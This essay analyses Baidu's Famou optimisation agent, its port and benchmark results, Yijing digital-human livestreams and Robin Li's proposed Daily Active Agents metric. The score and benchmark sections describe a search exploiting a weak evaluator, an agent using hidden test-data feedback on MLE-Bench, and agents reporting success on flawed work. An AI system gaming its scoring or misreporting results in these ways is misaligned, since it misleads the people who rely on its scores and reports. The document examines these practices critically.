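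### How Famou searches

*The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first version works. The user provides a problem and a way to score answers. Several agents with different settings then write programs that solve the problem, so the search starts from a varied set. A human expert can contribute ideas at this stage.

Famou sorts these programs by similarity into separate populations, called islands. On each island, a language model rewrites a good program (mutation) or combines two of them (crossover). An evaluator runs the new programs and scores them, and the best become parents in the next round. The islands occasionally exchange programs but mostly develop separately, so one early success can't take over the whole search. An expert can watch the scores and steer the search with a written instruction, for example to prioritize speed.

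Here is one round with invented numbers. Four ships are waiting for one berth. Ship A needs 4 hours to unload and should leave within 20 hours. Ship B needs 8 hours and should leave within 6, so it will be late whatever happens. Ship C needs 2 hours and should leave within 7, and ship D needs 3 and should leave within 8. The score is the ships' total lateness in hours, so lower is better.

| Program | Resulting order | Hours late |
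|---|---|---|
| Starting program: first come, first served | A, B, C, D | 22 |
| Starting program: shortest unloading time first | C, D, A, B | 11 |
| Starting program: earliest deadline first | B, C, D, A | 10 |
| Mutation: smallest gap between deadline and unloading time first | B, C, D, A | 10 |
| Crossover: smallest sum of deadline and unloading time first | C, D, B, A | 7 |

The deadline rule puts ship B first, which makes C and D late. The crossover combines parts of both parents and lets the two short jobs go ahead. Trying all 24 orders confirms that seven hours is the best possible result here. With 20 ships there are too many orders to check, so the search continues until further gains are too small to justify going on. The port can apply the surviving rule to tomorrow's ships as well, but a rule that suits these four may do badly with others, so it makes sense to score it on many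 different days.

There is decent evidence that this kind of search helps. Li and colleagues compared three systems on ten optimisation puzzles from programming contests, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro language model. An agent that kept correcting its own answer scored 1,201 on average, a specialised rival scored 1,879 and Famou scored 1,976. Famou was well ahead of the rival in long contests and slightly behind in short ones. Ten puzzles is a small sample, but they are closer to port scheduling than the benchmark Baidu usually advertises is.

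### Why the score matters so much

Suppose another program never unloads ship B. The other three ships leave on time, so the total lateness is zero, which beats every schedule that unloads all four. An evaluator that only added up the hours of lateness would make this program a parent of the next round. The evaluator therefore has to check that every ship is unloaded and that the schedule follows every other rule people at the port take for granted. No human planner would consider leaving a ship behind, but a search through thousands of programs is likely to eventually produce one that breaks any rule the evaluator doesn't check.

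Li and colleagues took precautions of this kind when they used Famou to speed up code for graphics chips. They cut the permitted numerical error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, to rule out code that gains speed through imprecise calculation.

The scoring also has to be automatic, because nobody can score thousands of schedules by hand. When the real result takes weeks to appear, the evaluator needs a simulation, and the search will exploit the simulation's errors too.

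People do much of the work of defining the problem. For Famou 3.0, engineers visit the customer and turn its rules and habits into constraints that the software can use, according to 机器之心's *AI自进化不止刷榜！百度智能云把RSI带进产业一线* (2026). Candidate solutions then go through a separate validation environment, and a person decides whether the best one goes live. The customer can return to an earlier version. Even so, in HK01's *助青島港效率提升10%！百度決策智能體｢伐謀2.0｣逾2千家企業申請*, Baidu's team described the unwritten knowledge of experienced workers as a major technical obstacle.

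### The 10.21% at Qingdao

In its May press release, Baidu said Famou improved performance at an automated port by 10.21% over "an already highly optimized baseline". HK01 identifies the port as Qingdao, in eastern China, and says Famou was first used there in May 2026. HK01 and Huanqiu both describe the 10.21% as a gain in an "absolute indicator" of A-TOS, the terminal's control system, but neither specifies the indicator. It could be the number of containers each crane moves per hour, the time ships spend at berth, or a simulation score, and a 10% gain could matter far more in one than in another.

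The baseline is probably A-TOS without Famou. The port had used A-TOS since 2022, and the system had already raised overall efficiency by 14.2% and cut the reshuffling of stacked containers by 15%, according to 国际在线's *【2026打卡中国】中外博主点赞全国产自主自动化码头智慧科技* (2026). An upgrade in April 2025 cut reshuffling by 5.17% and saved about 20 seconds per container, according to 오마이뉴스's *전통적인 항구에 'AI 두뇌'를 탑재하면 생기는 일* (2026). Unlike these figures, Famou's is reported without a named measure.

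If HK01's date is right, Baidu had less than two weeks of operating data when it announced the result on 13 May. That is a very short period for a port, where traffic changes with the weather and season. The figure may well come from a simulation or a replay of past traffic. Baidu did not name any outside body that had checked it.

Later news from the port neither confirms nor contradicts Baidu's claim. In July, 国际在线 still gave the terminal's crane record as 62.62 containers an hour, set in May 2025, but a record depends on a single ship, and Famou may have improved something else. The port also has its own agents for planning berths and arranging containers on ships, which *AI“入港”，山东港口青岛港向智而行* (宋, 2026) describes without mentioning Baidu. One of them went through 500 rounds of automatic improvement, much as Famou would. Because several systems work on the same operations, working out how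 much of any gain came from Famou would take a careful trial.

### Nine of the 15 hardest tasks

Baidu's other headline result comes from a public benchmark, so more of it can be checked. *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. An agent receives the task and the data, normally has 24 hours to train a model, and submits its predictions. The benchmark compares its score with the original human competitors' scores and awards the medal it would have earned. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires a top 10% finish.

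*When Agents Train Algorithms* defines the 15 hardest tasks as those that would take an experienced person more than ten hours to code. Baidu says Famou 2.0 won nine of them. According to Huanqiu, this means Famou placed first among comparable agents, including some that use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It didn't necessarily beat the human competitors, or even earn a medal.

In the leaderboard entry dated December 2025, Famou 2.0 won medals in six of the 15 hardest tasks (40%). If the nine wins came from those runs, at least three of them earned no medal. The wins may instead come from a later run, since Baidu announced its success on the hardest tasks only in April, according to 星岛头条's *百度指伐谋Agent 2.0夺全球第一 高难度任务领先同类Agent* (2026).

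| Agent | Date | Medals across all 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Famou, first version | October 2025 | 43.56% |
| Famou 2.0 | December 2025 | 59.56% |
| Disarray | February 2026 | 77.78%, marked for known leakage |
| Famou 2.0, later run | Spring 2026 | 64.44% |
| MLEvolve | Reported June 2026 | 65.3%, in 12 hours |

The first two Famou entries ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results, like DuMate's benchmark scores, reflect Baidu's harness and not its ERNIE model. The improvement from 43.56% to 59.56% on an unchanged model is impressive.

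Disarray, a start-up's agent, scored much higher but used feedback from the hidden test data. The organisers separated such entries from the main ranking on 23 March, which put Famou's new score of 64.44% in first place, according to *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot* by Machine Heart (机器之心). The article describes Famou's run as using no private feedback or outside data.

A critic has disputed that. Baidu's public code for Famou reportedly includes an example that grades each candidate on the hidden test data and uses the result to guide the search. The example doesn't prove that the leaderboard runs did the same. If they did, Famou was choosing candidates using the same data that determined its final score. That would be a serious problem for this kind of agent, because a search that keeps the best of hundreds of candidates also keeps those that did well on one particular test by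 luck.

Famou no longer has the highest reported score. In June, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and East China Normal University reported that their agent MLEvolve scored 65.3% in half the usual time, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv. That is less than one percentage point above Famou's score. These are the latest traceable results on the full benchmark. Its organisers plan to replace the leaderboard because several tasks accidentally reveal their answers.

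### From linear to exponential?

Robin Li argued in May that agents which check their own work and act on the result could turn linear efficiency gains into exponential ones. According to HK01, he also said that such agents can evolve without limit.

Self-checking makes the search faster because Famou can try another schedule immediately, while a human team might need to meet first. But the gains would be exponential only if each improvement made the next one larger, and the published results mostly show each improvement being smaller than the last.

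Li and colleagues used Famou to improve a model that predicts which credit-card customers will default. The model's score rose from 0.7951 to 0.7964 in the first seven rounds. Progress then slowed, and the score took another 46 rounds to reach 0.7981. When Famou packed circles into a square, the big improvements came within 25 rounds and small refinements followed.

Similar agents show the same pattern. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an agent called MLEvolver that made graphics-chip code 2.08 times as fast within ten rounds, 2.67 times as fast after 50, and 2.99 times as fast after 100. Two older agents improved by only 0.8% and 5.2% in the second half of the run.

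This is expected, because most industrial problems have a limit. No program can get the four ships out with less than seven hours of lateness. At Qingdao, the record for containers per crane per hour rose from 43.8 in 2019 to 60.18 in 2022, but only to 62.62 by 2025, according to 오마이뉴스.

Robin Li could make a better argument by replying that he meant agents that get better at solving problems with each success, but that describes a future version of Famou. Li Annan, who heads Famou, told 机器之心 that self-evolution has three stages: automatic search towards a fixed goal, continual learning from real operations, and finally AI that improves itself. Li Annan put most current work in the industry, and many of Famou's past projects, in the first stage.

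The gains can still be large. In two chip-design tests with the software company 立芯科技, Famou cut the number of optimisation rounds from 29 to 11 in one and from 36 to 20 in the other. A company could also use Famou on more processes, but the savings would grow roughly linearly with the number of processes.

### Customers and contracts

*从Token到DAA，百度重算Agent这笔账* (郑, 2026) reports that Li Annan described two kinds of Famou customer in July. Large manufacturers, energy companies and ports usually have Famou installed on their own systems, on project contracts that typically last about three years. For them, an efficiency gain of a few per cent can be worth a lot of money. Companies that lead their region or specialist field, with an annual output of RMB 1 billion to 10 billion, are more likely to subscribe through Baidu's public cloud and pay by use. Li Annan called this much cheaper than a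 private installation, but the article gives no prices for either.

The number of customers is uncertain. HK01 reports in its article that more than 2,000 companies use Famou, but in its headline that more than 2,000 have *applied*. Neither figure shows how many companies run it on a given day, which a daily count would need.

One of Baidu's named examples is the car-design company 阿尔特, which cut an air-resistance test from ten hours to a few minutes, according to 星岛头条. Machine Heart reports that the error is below 5%, which suggests that a quick prediction has replaced a slow simulation. That is useful for comparing early designs, though engineers would presumably still want the full simulation before building the car. Another example is CITIC aiBank (中信百信银行), which improved its ability to tell risky borrowers from safe ones by 2.41%.

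In Ejin Horo Banner, a district of Ordos in Inner Mongolia, Famou's traffic-light control reportedly cut the average delay per vehicle by 18% and peak travel times by more than 50%. Delay is only part of a journey, so the two figures must cover different roads or times of day. All these results come from Baidu or its customers.

The need to send engineers to each customer is probably the main limit on Famou's growth. 机器之心 reports that Baidu wants Famou to run more independently, because it can't easily expand if every customer needs an engineer on site for a long time. But the engineers also discover unwritten rules, such as the one at the port.

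### How a digital-human livestream works

Suppose a merchant uses Yijing, Baidu's digital-human platform, to sell protein bars to viewers in Mexico. The steps below are typical of digital-human systems in general.

1. **Script:** The merchant supplies the product details, and a language model writes a sales talk in Spanish. Somebody should check claims such as the protein content before the broadcast.
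2. **Voice:** Speech software reads the script aloud, in a stock voice or in a copy of a real person's.
3. **Lips and gestures:** A video model matches the presenter's face to the sound. The lips have to close for a "p" or a "b", for example, and viewers notice quickly when they don't.
4. **Answers:** Viewers type questions. A language model chooses which to answer and drafts replies from the product details, which then go through the voice and video steps within seconds.

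The last step is the riskiest because nobody can review an answer before viewers hear it. If a viewer asks whether the bars are safe for someone with a peanut allergy, a plausible guess could seriously harm that person. A careful merchant would restrict the presenter to approved facts and send all other questions to a human.

Baidu lists separate agents for writing scripts, producing videos and editing them, and says Yijing can generate from a few minutes to several hours of content. The international edition lets merchants run livestreams around the clock in several countries. Roadshowing's *万物一体 Agents at Scale百度AI开发者大会*, an automatic summary of the May conference, mentions a fitness influencer's campaign for protein bars and a short advertising film made with Coca-Cola.

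Baidu claims that lip movements in Yijing's 12 languages are at the level of a native speaker. Dolphin Research, in its notes on Baidu's first-quarter results, reports 24 languages for the overseas platform, including Spanish, French and Thai. The larger number may include languages that have scripts and voices but less accurate lip movements.

According to the same notes, the cost of Baidu's digital humans fell by about 80% in two quarters. A merchant could run about five streams for the former price of one, but wouldn't necessarily attract five times as many buyers.

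### Is a digital human more trustworthy?

Robin Li called a digital human "an agent you can see" and argued that its voice, expressions and gestures make it more trustworthy. He could have meant that people are more likely to trust it or that it deserves more trust.

A 2022 study in the journal *PNAS* by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid gives some support to the first meaning. Participants rated computer-generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy than real ones, on average. But the study used still images, and a pleasant face is only a small part of a sales pitch.

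People may react differently when they know they are dealing with a machine. Xueming Luo and colleagues tested this in a field experiment published in *Marketing Science* in 2019. More than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as skilled human staff, but when the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. The study is several years old and the chatbots had no faces, so the effect on a livestream today could be much smaller.

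The experiment's second condition is the relevant one in China, where national rules in force since September 2025 require AI-generated video to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Yijing's viewers should therefore know that the presenter is artificial, if they notice the label. If Baidu wants to show that digital humans inspire trust, it should test labelled presenters against human ones.

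The case that people *should* trust a digital human more is weaker. A face doesn't make the answer about peanuts more accurate, and it may make a wrong answer more convincing. A human host can also taste the protein bar. The best argument for Li's view is that a digital presenter can stick to an approved script for hours, while a tired or excited human might exaggerate. Merchants could check this by comparing return rates for products sold by each kind of host.

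## The argument for counting agents instead of tokens or users

Robin Li made the case for Daily Active Agents (DAA) first in his conference speech on 13 May 2026, and again on 15 July in a signed article in the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. The article was about how China should evaluate its AI economy. Taken together, the two contain roughly this argument:

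1. Token consumption measures cost and input, not benefit and output.
2. Daily active users (DAU) measure attention.
3. An agent's worth lies in the work it finishes.
4. The number of agents that deliver results each day tracks the amount of finished work.
5. So that number should be the main measure of how well an AI platform, or a whole AI economy, is doing.

In May, Li made the claim about tokens in almost these words, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】百度李彥宏：AI時代度量衡或為日活智能體數(DAA)，而非Token消耗* (2026). The explicit criticism of DAU comes mostly from KrASIA's article on the speech. The conclusion depends on a link between the number of agents and the amount of finished work, but that link is largely implicit.

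### Are tokens only a cost?

Tokens are a cost to companies that buy them and revenue to companies that sell them, such as Baidu. KrASIA reports that Baidu is turning its model service into what it calls a "token foundry". Tokens are the output of such a business, much as kilowatt-hours are the output of a power station. Some Chinese officials think of tokens in the same way. In May, a Guiyang Daily (2026) page on how provinces can speed up their "token economy" described Guangdong as turning sea wind into computing power and green electricity into tokens.

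Token use is also some evidence of demand, because companies rarely keep paying for a service they find useless. The market research firm IDC argued in the spring of 2026 that tokens are both a cost and a measure of a company's future competitiveness.

Li could accept all this and reply that the seller's revenue doesn't measure the buyer's benefit. Demand is a good sign of benefit only if buyers judge well, and many seem unsure what they are getting. According to IDC, more than 60% of leading Chinese companies had begun to use generative AI in their core processes, and over 30% of those had AI costs they couldn't control. One engineer who uses AI heavily can run up more than $100,000 a year in AI costs.

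The stronger argument for Li's view is that a token has no stable value. IDC expects token prices to fall by about 30% a year, so a company that keeps its spending constant can double its token use in two years. IDC also puts the price of mainstream Chinese models at between a sixth and a tenth of that of foreign rivals such as Google's Gemini, which complicates the popular comparison of Chinese and American token use. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, reports that Chinese models passed American ones in weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in early March. But if both countries sold the same number of tokens and the Chinese ones cost an eighth as much, Chinese companies would earn an eighth of the revenue.

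Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. If one agent uses 200,000 tokens to write a report on 60 contracts, and another rereads every file and uses 2 million to write the same report, the second agent's token count is ten times as high. If Baidu's engineers get more out of each token, the token count will fall while customers get the same work.

Token totals are still good evidence that people and companies are using far more AI, though only weak evidence of how much useful work they get from it. China's daily token use rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Guiyang Daily, a 1,400-fold increase. Even if prices fell by 90% over the same period, the tokens used each day would be worth about 140 times as much.

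### Token totals as achievements

Both companies and governments advertise their token totals. Google's monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion in April 2024 to about 1,000 trillion in 2025, according to a research note from the Bank of China (2025). China's figure of 140 trillion a day was in the headline of Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026), a July article about China's confidence in selling tokens abroad. The same figure appeared in November, when it was eight months old, in an official blue book at the World Internet Conference (Global Times, 2026).

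Li's proposal didn't change this habit quickly. The July article described tokens as the common thread of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Baidu and IDC presented their report on DAA. In August, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) credited Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, with more than 180 trillion tokens a day.

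That is more than the whole country's total in March. Use may have grown since then, or the two figures may cover different things. Doubao had 382 million monthly users, so its total comes to about 470,000 tokens per user per day, far more than ordinary chat would need. The total presumably includes tokens used by businesses that run ByteDance's models.

Even shoppers now buy tokens. During a shopping festival in November, the livestreamer Li Jiaqi sold 100,000 monthly memberships of Alibaba's office agent QwenWork in 30 minutes. Global Times equates this to about 2 trillion tokens, or 20 million per buyer. The sale was a success for Alibaba, but the buyers had not yet got any work out of the agent that evening.

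### What happened when staff competed to use tokens

Li's July article attacks "token leaderboards" and contests to burn tokens. *Token 叙事退潮，DAA 重新定义 AI 价值标准* (山上, 2026), a column favourable to Baidu, describes the practices he probably had in mind. Meta and Amazon ranked employees by token use, and some employees invented tasks of no practical value to move up the ranking. Meta's staff used more than 70 trillion tokens in a month, about half of what China used in a day, and the top-ranked employee used 281 billion.

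The column puts Meta's cost at nearly $1 billion, or about $14 per million tokens. At that price, the top employee's usage would have cost around $4 million in a month. The true cost was probably lower, because large customers usually get discounts and providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed. Both companies eventually stopped the rankings, and an Amazon executive told staff not to use AI for its own sake.

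Uber had no such contest, but it gave the coding agent Claude Code to more than 5,000 engineers at the start of the year and spent its whole annual AI budget in less than four months. Its chief operating officer later acknowledged that there was no significant direct link between token use and valuable products released. Some of the benefit may have been hard to see, for example if engineers fixed old faults instead of releasing new features. Still, a company that had spent so much had good reason to point to results if it could find them.

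The leaderboards are an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people are rewarded for raising it. They are a good reason not to reward employees for using tokens, but a much weaker reason to adopt DAA, because an employee who can waste tokens overnight can just as easily set fifty agents to summarise the same file. 山上 similarly warns companies not to replace the token leaderboard with an agent leaderboard.

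### Do daily users measure only attention?

KrASIA compares a user who listens to a chatbot for an hour with an agent that works alone for five minutes and delivers a complex business result. The agent may well create more value, but a daily active user (DAU) metric counts only the chatbot user. If a manager set ten agents to run every night and didn't open the app for a week, DAU would record no activity on those days.

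The best defence of DAU is that it counts people who choose to use a service. Those who come back every day presumably find it useful, and those who pay for a subscription are also customers. A user count is also harder to inflate than an agent count, because a company can't create more people.

KrASIA's main evidence against this defence is Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic had far fewer users than OpenAI, but at the start of 2026 its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, partly because some customers were willing to pay $200 a month. Each additional user of a free chatbot, by contrast, adds to the computing bill. This is a convincing case against judging AI companies by their number of users. But KrASIA's evidence of Anthropic's success is revenue, and it doesn't report how many agents Anthropic's customers ran.

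### Is the worth of an agent in the finished work?

Most people would agree that the finished work matters more than the tokens used, at least for the tasks Baidu advertises. 山上 gives the example of a 70-year-old man who films wildlife in the Changbai Mountains and has more than 100 terabytes of video. Going through it had become more tiring than filming. He asked DuMate to pick out the clips with animals in them, put them in a new folder and write a monitoring log. He doesn't care how many tokens this took, as long as the folder and the log are right.

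Some useful agents rarely finish anything, though. An agent that watches a bank's payments for fraud may find nothing for weeks, but the bank should still keep it running. Li could reply that "no fraud today" is also a result. This is reasonable, but counting such results would make it harder to exclude useless agents, because a broken fraud detector would report the same thing.

The quality of the work is also hard to judge, as it was with the office manager's contracts. If DuMate missed a rare leopard in the videos, the folder would still look complete.

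### Agents as employees: the evolution theory

Li's wider account of how agents, people and companies evolve helps explain why he counts agents. He calls this account the "evolution theory of the AI era" (杨, 2026, *AI竞争从智力转向执行 李彦宏：日活智能体数或超100亿*).

Li's claims about people and companies matter most for the metric. He regards the "super individual", someone who can be builder, founder and creator at once, as a company's new smallest productive unit. He describes agents as "digital employees" that a company can recruit without limit, and he told chief executives to work out an "agent-first strategy". If he is right, DAA counts the new workforce, while counting people understates what a company can do because one person may direct a single agent and another may direct a hundred.

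The metric has much less to do with the idea of evolution. Famou evolves its programs in a fairly literal sense, but for people and companies the word is a metaphor for learning and reorganising. DAA could be a good measure even if agents never improved themselves, as long as they did useful work.

### Does the number of agents track the work?

If agents are employees, DAA resembles a headcount, which measures an input. Li doesn't seem to judge companies by how many people they have. In the same speech, according to UDN, he recommended giving staff more authority, cutting layers of management, reducing the division of labour, and replacing "human-wave tactics" with a higher density of talent. It is hard to see why a company that shouldn't rely on large numbers of staff should be proud of using large numbers of agents.

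A human headcount is some evidence of value because every employee costs a salary, and an employer who keeps 1,000 people presumably expects most of them to earn it. A count of digital employees is weaker evidence. Their supply is unlimited and each additional agent costs very little, so a company has little reason to shut down the unproductive ones.

Li's best reply is that DAA counts only agents that deliver results that day. China Merchants Bank, for example, has deployed more than 800 agent applications, according to HK01. DAA would exclude any that sat idle or failed that day, which a simple count of deployed agents would include.

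How much stricter this is depends on what counts as delivering. If any output counts, DAA is like an attendance record, which 山上 warns doesn't show how well the work went. DAA comes much closer to measuring useful output if somebody has to accept and use the result.

A loose count of agents could easily be several times as high as a strict one. IDC found that companies in the Asia-Pacific region ran an average of 17.9 trials of generative AI each in 2025. About 34.5% of the trials, or roughly six per company, went into regular use, and about 37% of the services in use, or roughly two per company, met their business targets. Not all of these were agents, and results have probably improved since.

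Even a strict count doesn't measure how much each agent achieves. KrASIA cites Famou's reported 10.21% gain at Qingdao port as the kind of value DAA is meant to capture, but Famou would add the same amount to the count if the gain were 1%. In another of Baidu's examples, Famou assigned 404 jobs to 82 injection-moulding machines and raised productivity by 6.31%, yet it would add no more to a simple count than an agent that sorts one person's email.

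DAA can also fall when agents get better. Suppose a company replaces five agents with one that does all their work. The company gets the same results with less to supervise, but its DAA drops by 80%. Li objected to tokens because they don't measure output, and DAA has much the same fault.

DAU was useful even though it was also crude, counting someone who opened an app for five seconds the same as someone who stayed for two hours. This partly supports DAA, but a person has only 24 hours of attention a day, which limits how much users can differ, and the differences tend to even out over millions of people. Agents have no such limit, and their owner decides whether to run one large agent or fifty small ones. DAA is therefore more promising for tracking one company over time, with a fixed definition, than for comparing companies.

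### Should it be the main measure?

Showing that tokens and users are poor measures doesn't prove that DAA is the best one, because a company could instead count completed tasks, hours saved or additional profit. Completed tasks are the most obvious alternative, since Li says finished work is what matters. Tasks vary in size, but so do agents, and a count of tasks at least rises when an agent does more of them. Baidu already counts completed tasks for its own agents.

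Li could argue that profit arrives too late to guide decisions and depends on many things besides AI. Companies need earlier signs that a project is working, and DAA might be one of them. According to 山上's description of the July report, IDC gives DAA a similar role. Token counts measure what a company spends, DAA measures how many agents are at work, and revenue, costs and efficiency show the business result. IDC also wants companies to look at completion rates and how often people have to take over. This seems more sensible than relying on DAA alone, but it is a weaker claim than Li's, because DAA becomes one figure among several. IDC was also not an independent judge, since it published the report with Baidu.

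Li's later remarks add to the case for looking at business results. At the Baidu World event in November, he discussed why spending on tokens keeps rising when revenue and profit don't, a question he attributed to company bosses. According to *【ＡＩ】李彥宏：AI下一幕是智能組織，百度內部DAA一年內增6倍至3.7萬* (黃, 2026), he answered that companies had replaced the motor but hadn't redesigned the factory. He said they should break down the boundaries between jobs, record what experienced staff know, and build feedback into their processes. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that a company can have thousands of active agents without much gain in revenue or profit.

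### The policy argument in the *People's Daily*

The July article applies the argument to the whole economy. Li argues that if China judges AI by inputs and consumption, people will favour input over output, building large models without regard to their use and competing to burn tokens. Money and talent will then circulate within the technology sector, and less will reach factories and public services. 牛彈琴 says in *李彥宏《人民日報》談DAA 牛彈琴：AI賦能實體經濟連接最厚底牌* that the article presents DAA as a way to steer resources from chips and models towards the use of AI in industry.

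Official policy was already moving in this direction. Jiang reported in *Baidu founder Robin Li casts AI as the driver* that an earlier commentary by Li in the same newspaper had matched the government's "AI Plus" campaign to use AI across the economy. Shortly before the July article, three national authorities issued guidelines calling for agents to be used in real industrial and everyday settings. On 23 July, Beijing issued measures requiring each of its districts to choose a priority area for applying AI. These policies didn't require DAA, but officials who want to promote agents may well want a number such as DAA to report.

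The argument that measures influence spending is convincing. The employees at Meta changed their behaviour for a place in a ranking, and officials with budgets have stronger reasons to care about their figures. It is much less clear that DAA would send the money to industry. An agent in a steelworks and an agent that writes advertisements each count once, but the steelworks agent may need months of work by engineers. An official who wanted a high count quickly would do better to subsidise simple office agents. To favour industry, the government would have to count agents separately by sector or give industrial agents more weight.

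Baidu has an interest in which measure is used. By Beijing's account, ByteDance has an overwhelming lead in token use, so a new measure would give Baidu a fresh start. But Baidu's cloud and chip businesses would lose sales if customers cut back on computing. Li probably expects that they won't, since running large numbers of agents takes a lot of computing. These interests are a reason to want evidence from companies that don't sell agents, though they don't make his argument wrong.

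### Is China well placed to lead?

Li claims that China can lead in this kind of AI because it has the world's richest range of applications, most complete industrial chain and largest digital market. He argues that this gives Chinese developers varied, real demand from the start and constant feedback from fields such as industry, transport, finance and government.

The opportunity is large. China had more than 700 million generative AI users in June 2026, and over 30% of its larger manufacturers used AI, according to official figures reported by Global Times. A port or factory that uses an agent every day also produces practical feedback that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

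But many possible uses don't guarantee many paying customers. The report values China's 2025 market for enterprise agents at RMB 21.2 billion, or about $3 billion. That is small compared with the $14 billion a year that Anthropic alone was earning at the start of 2026, although the two figures cover different products and Anthropic sells worldwide. According to the Bank of China's 2025 note, the United States leads in turning AI into a business and has customers who are more willing to pay. DAA could be high despite this weakness, because an agent counts whether or not anyone pays for its work.

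## What counts as one daily active agent

Since May 2026, Baidu and IDC have given descriptions of DAA that don't all cover the same agents. etnet reported Li's original Chinese wording, and KrASIA gave a slightly narrower version in English. The July descriptions come from 牛彈琴 and the technology news site 钛媒体, which covered IDC's report in *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*.

| Date and occasion | An agent counts on a given day if it... |
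|---|---|
| May, Li's speech (etnet) | works for people and delivers results |
| After the speech (KrASIA) | completes an end-to-end task in a real setting |
| 15 July, Li's newspaper article (钛媒体) | completes and delivers a valuable task |
| July, plan for a Baidu–IDC white paper (牛彈琴) | enters a business process, carries out tasks, delivers results and creates value |
| 17 July, IDC's report (钛媒体) | really enters a business process, completes tasks and creates value |

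The 70-year-old who had DuMate sort his wildlife videos would add one agent to the count under Li's May wording. IDC's wording, read literally, would exclude that agent because his hobby isn't a business process, though Baidu probably didn't intend to leave out everyone who uses DuMate privately. KrASIA's term "end-to-end" could also exclude an agent that drafts replies for a person to check and send, because it completes only part of the job.

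"Creates value" is the hardest condition to apply. A company that could already tell which of its agents create value would have little need to use the number of active agents as a sign of value.

The white paper was supposed to settle the definition, but IDC published a "pre-release" of a report on 17 July, according to 钛媒体, and it is unclear whether a full version followed. IDC had already published the report's forecast for 2030 in January, as a count of "active agents", according to *WAIC 2026*, a critical column in 钛媒体. Li's definition of the metric didn't exist then, so IDC can't have based the forecast on it.

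黃 reported that in November Li gave a daily average of active agents inside Baidu and, separately, a weekly number of "effective tasks". The report gives no criteria for either, so it's unclear whether an agent must finish an effective task to count as active.

### The count as a formula

Li's phrase about delivering results suggests a fairly strict count. Written out, it would be:

**DAA on a given day = the number of distinct agents that completed at least one accepted task on that day**

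In symbols, DAA(d) = |{a : A(a, d) ≥ 1}|, where A(a, d) is the number of tasks by agent *a* that somebody accepted on day *d*, and the vertical bars give the number of agents in the set. This is a reconstruction, not a formula that Baidu or IDC has published. To use it, a company has to decide what counts as one agent, what counts as activity, who accepts the result and how to remove duplicates.

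Suppose 200 people in an office use DuMate on the same day. Each person has set up three agents, for email, invoices and travel. Each agent runs twice, and each run starts five sub-agents. The office has one daily active agent if Baidu counts products, 200 if it counts each person's DuMate, 600 if it counts the agents people set up, 1,200 if it counts runs, and 7,200 if it counts both runs and sub-agents.

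Robot makers have a similar problem. The Chinese company 智元 shipped about 5,200 robots in 2025, but only about 1,300 were full-size humanoids, according to 钛媒体. Robots are physical objects, so people can agree on how many there are even if they disagree about what to call them, but the number of agents depends on how an agent is defined.

An agent could count as active when it is switched on, when somebody calls it, when it produces output or when it finishes a task. The formula requires a finished task, which fits Li's wording best but undercounts agents that work on long jobs. An agent that works for 30 days on a factory's production plan and delivers it on the last day counts on only one day, while an agent that sorts a few emails every morning counts on all 30. This undercounting will matter more as agents take on longer tasks.

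The most important decision, and the hardest to get right, is how to judge whether the agent has done the task acceptably. The simplest method is to rely on the agent's own report, but an agent that misread a contract would usually still report success. An automatic test is better where one exists, as it often does for code. For much office work, a person has to check the result.

OpenAI recommends that companies define "done" separately for each kind of work, according to @IT's *「安いモデルで3回やり直し」と「高いモデルで一発完了」 コストが低いのはどっち？* (2026). A support team might require a resolved enquiry, engineers might require code that has passed its tests, and lawyers might require an accurate contract review delivered on time.

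Some companies already collect the necessary evidence. Staff at companies that use 容联云's customer-service software confirm or correct what the agent does, according to Yicai's *智能体的账，该怎么算？* (2026). A company could count those confirmations. But Yicai warns that checking the agent's work can leave staff with a heavier mental load than before. People may also stop reading what they approve, as with DuMate's permission requests.

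Acceptance can also come late. If DuMate delivers a report on Monday and the finance director rejects it on Wednesday, Monday's count was one too high. The company therefore has to keep a strict count provisional for a few days or treat silence as acceptance, which makes the count much less strict.

An agent can be counted twice even when everybody agrees on what an agent is. DuMate's phone app and PC version share the same task, so one agent may appear in two logs. An update may give an old agent a new identification number. If a bank runs an agent on Baidu's cloud, the bank and Baidu can both reasonably count it, which becomes a problem only when their totals are added together, as any worldwide count like Li's 10 billion would require.

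### The same work under three rules

The table below applies three possible rules to eight cases.

- **Run rule:** every run of an agent or sub-agent counts if it returns any output.
- **Customer rule:** each agent counts once for each customer who uses it, if its software marks at least one task as finished. Sub-agents, and other agents it calls, count as part of it.
- **Acceptance rule:** each agent counts once, however many customers it has, if somebody outside the software accepts at least one result. Sub-agents and other agents it calls again count as part of it.

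| Case, on one day | Run rule | Customer rule | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong agent writes a market report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A main agent and 100 sub-agents write the same report | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| One hosted agent answers a question for each of a million people | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| An agent checks an inbox every ten minutes and finds no mail | 144 | 1 | 0 |
| DuMate sorts a folder wrongly and a person redoes the job | 1 | 1 | 0 |
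| DuMate calls Miaoda and Famou for one request | At least 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A Yijing presenter is live for 24 hours and restarts every hour | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 pupils use an app that Miaoda built last week | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the hosted agent, the day's count is at least 274 agents under the run rule, six under the customer rule and four under the acceptance rule. Including it raises the run and customer counts above a million and the acceptance count to five.

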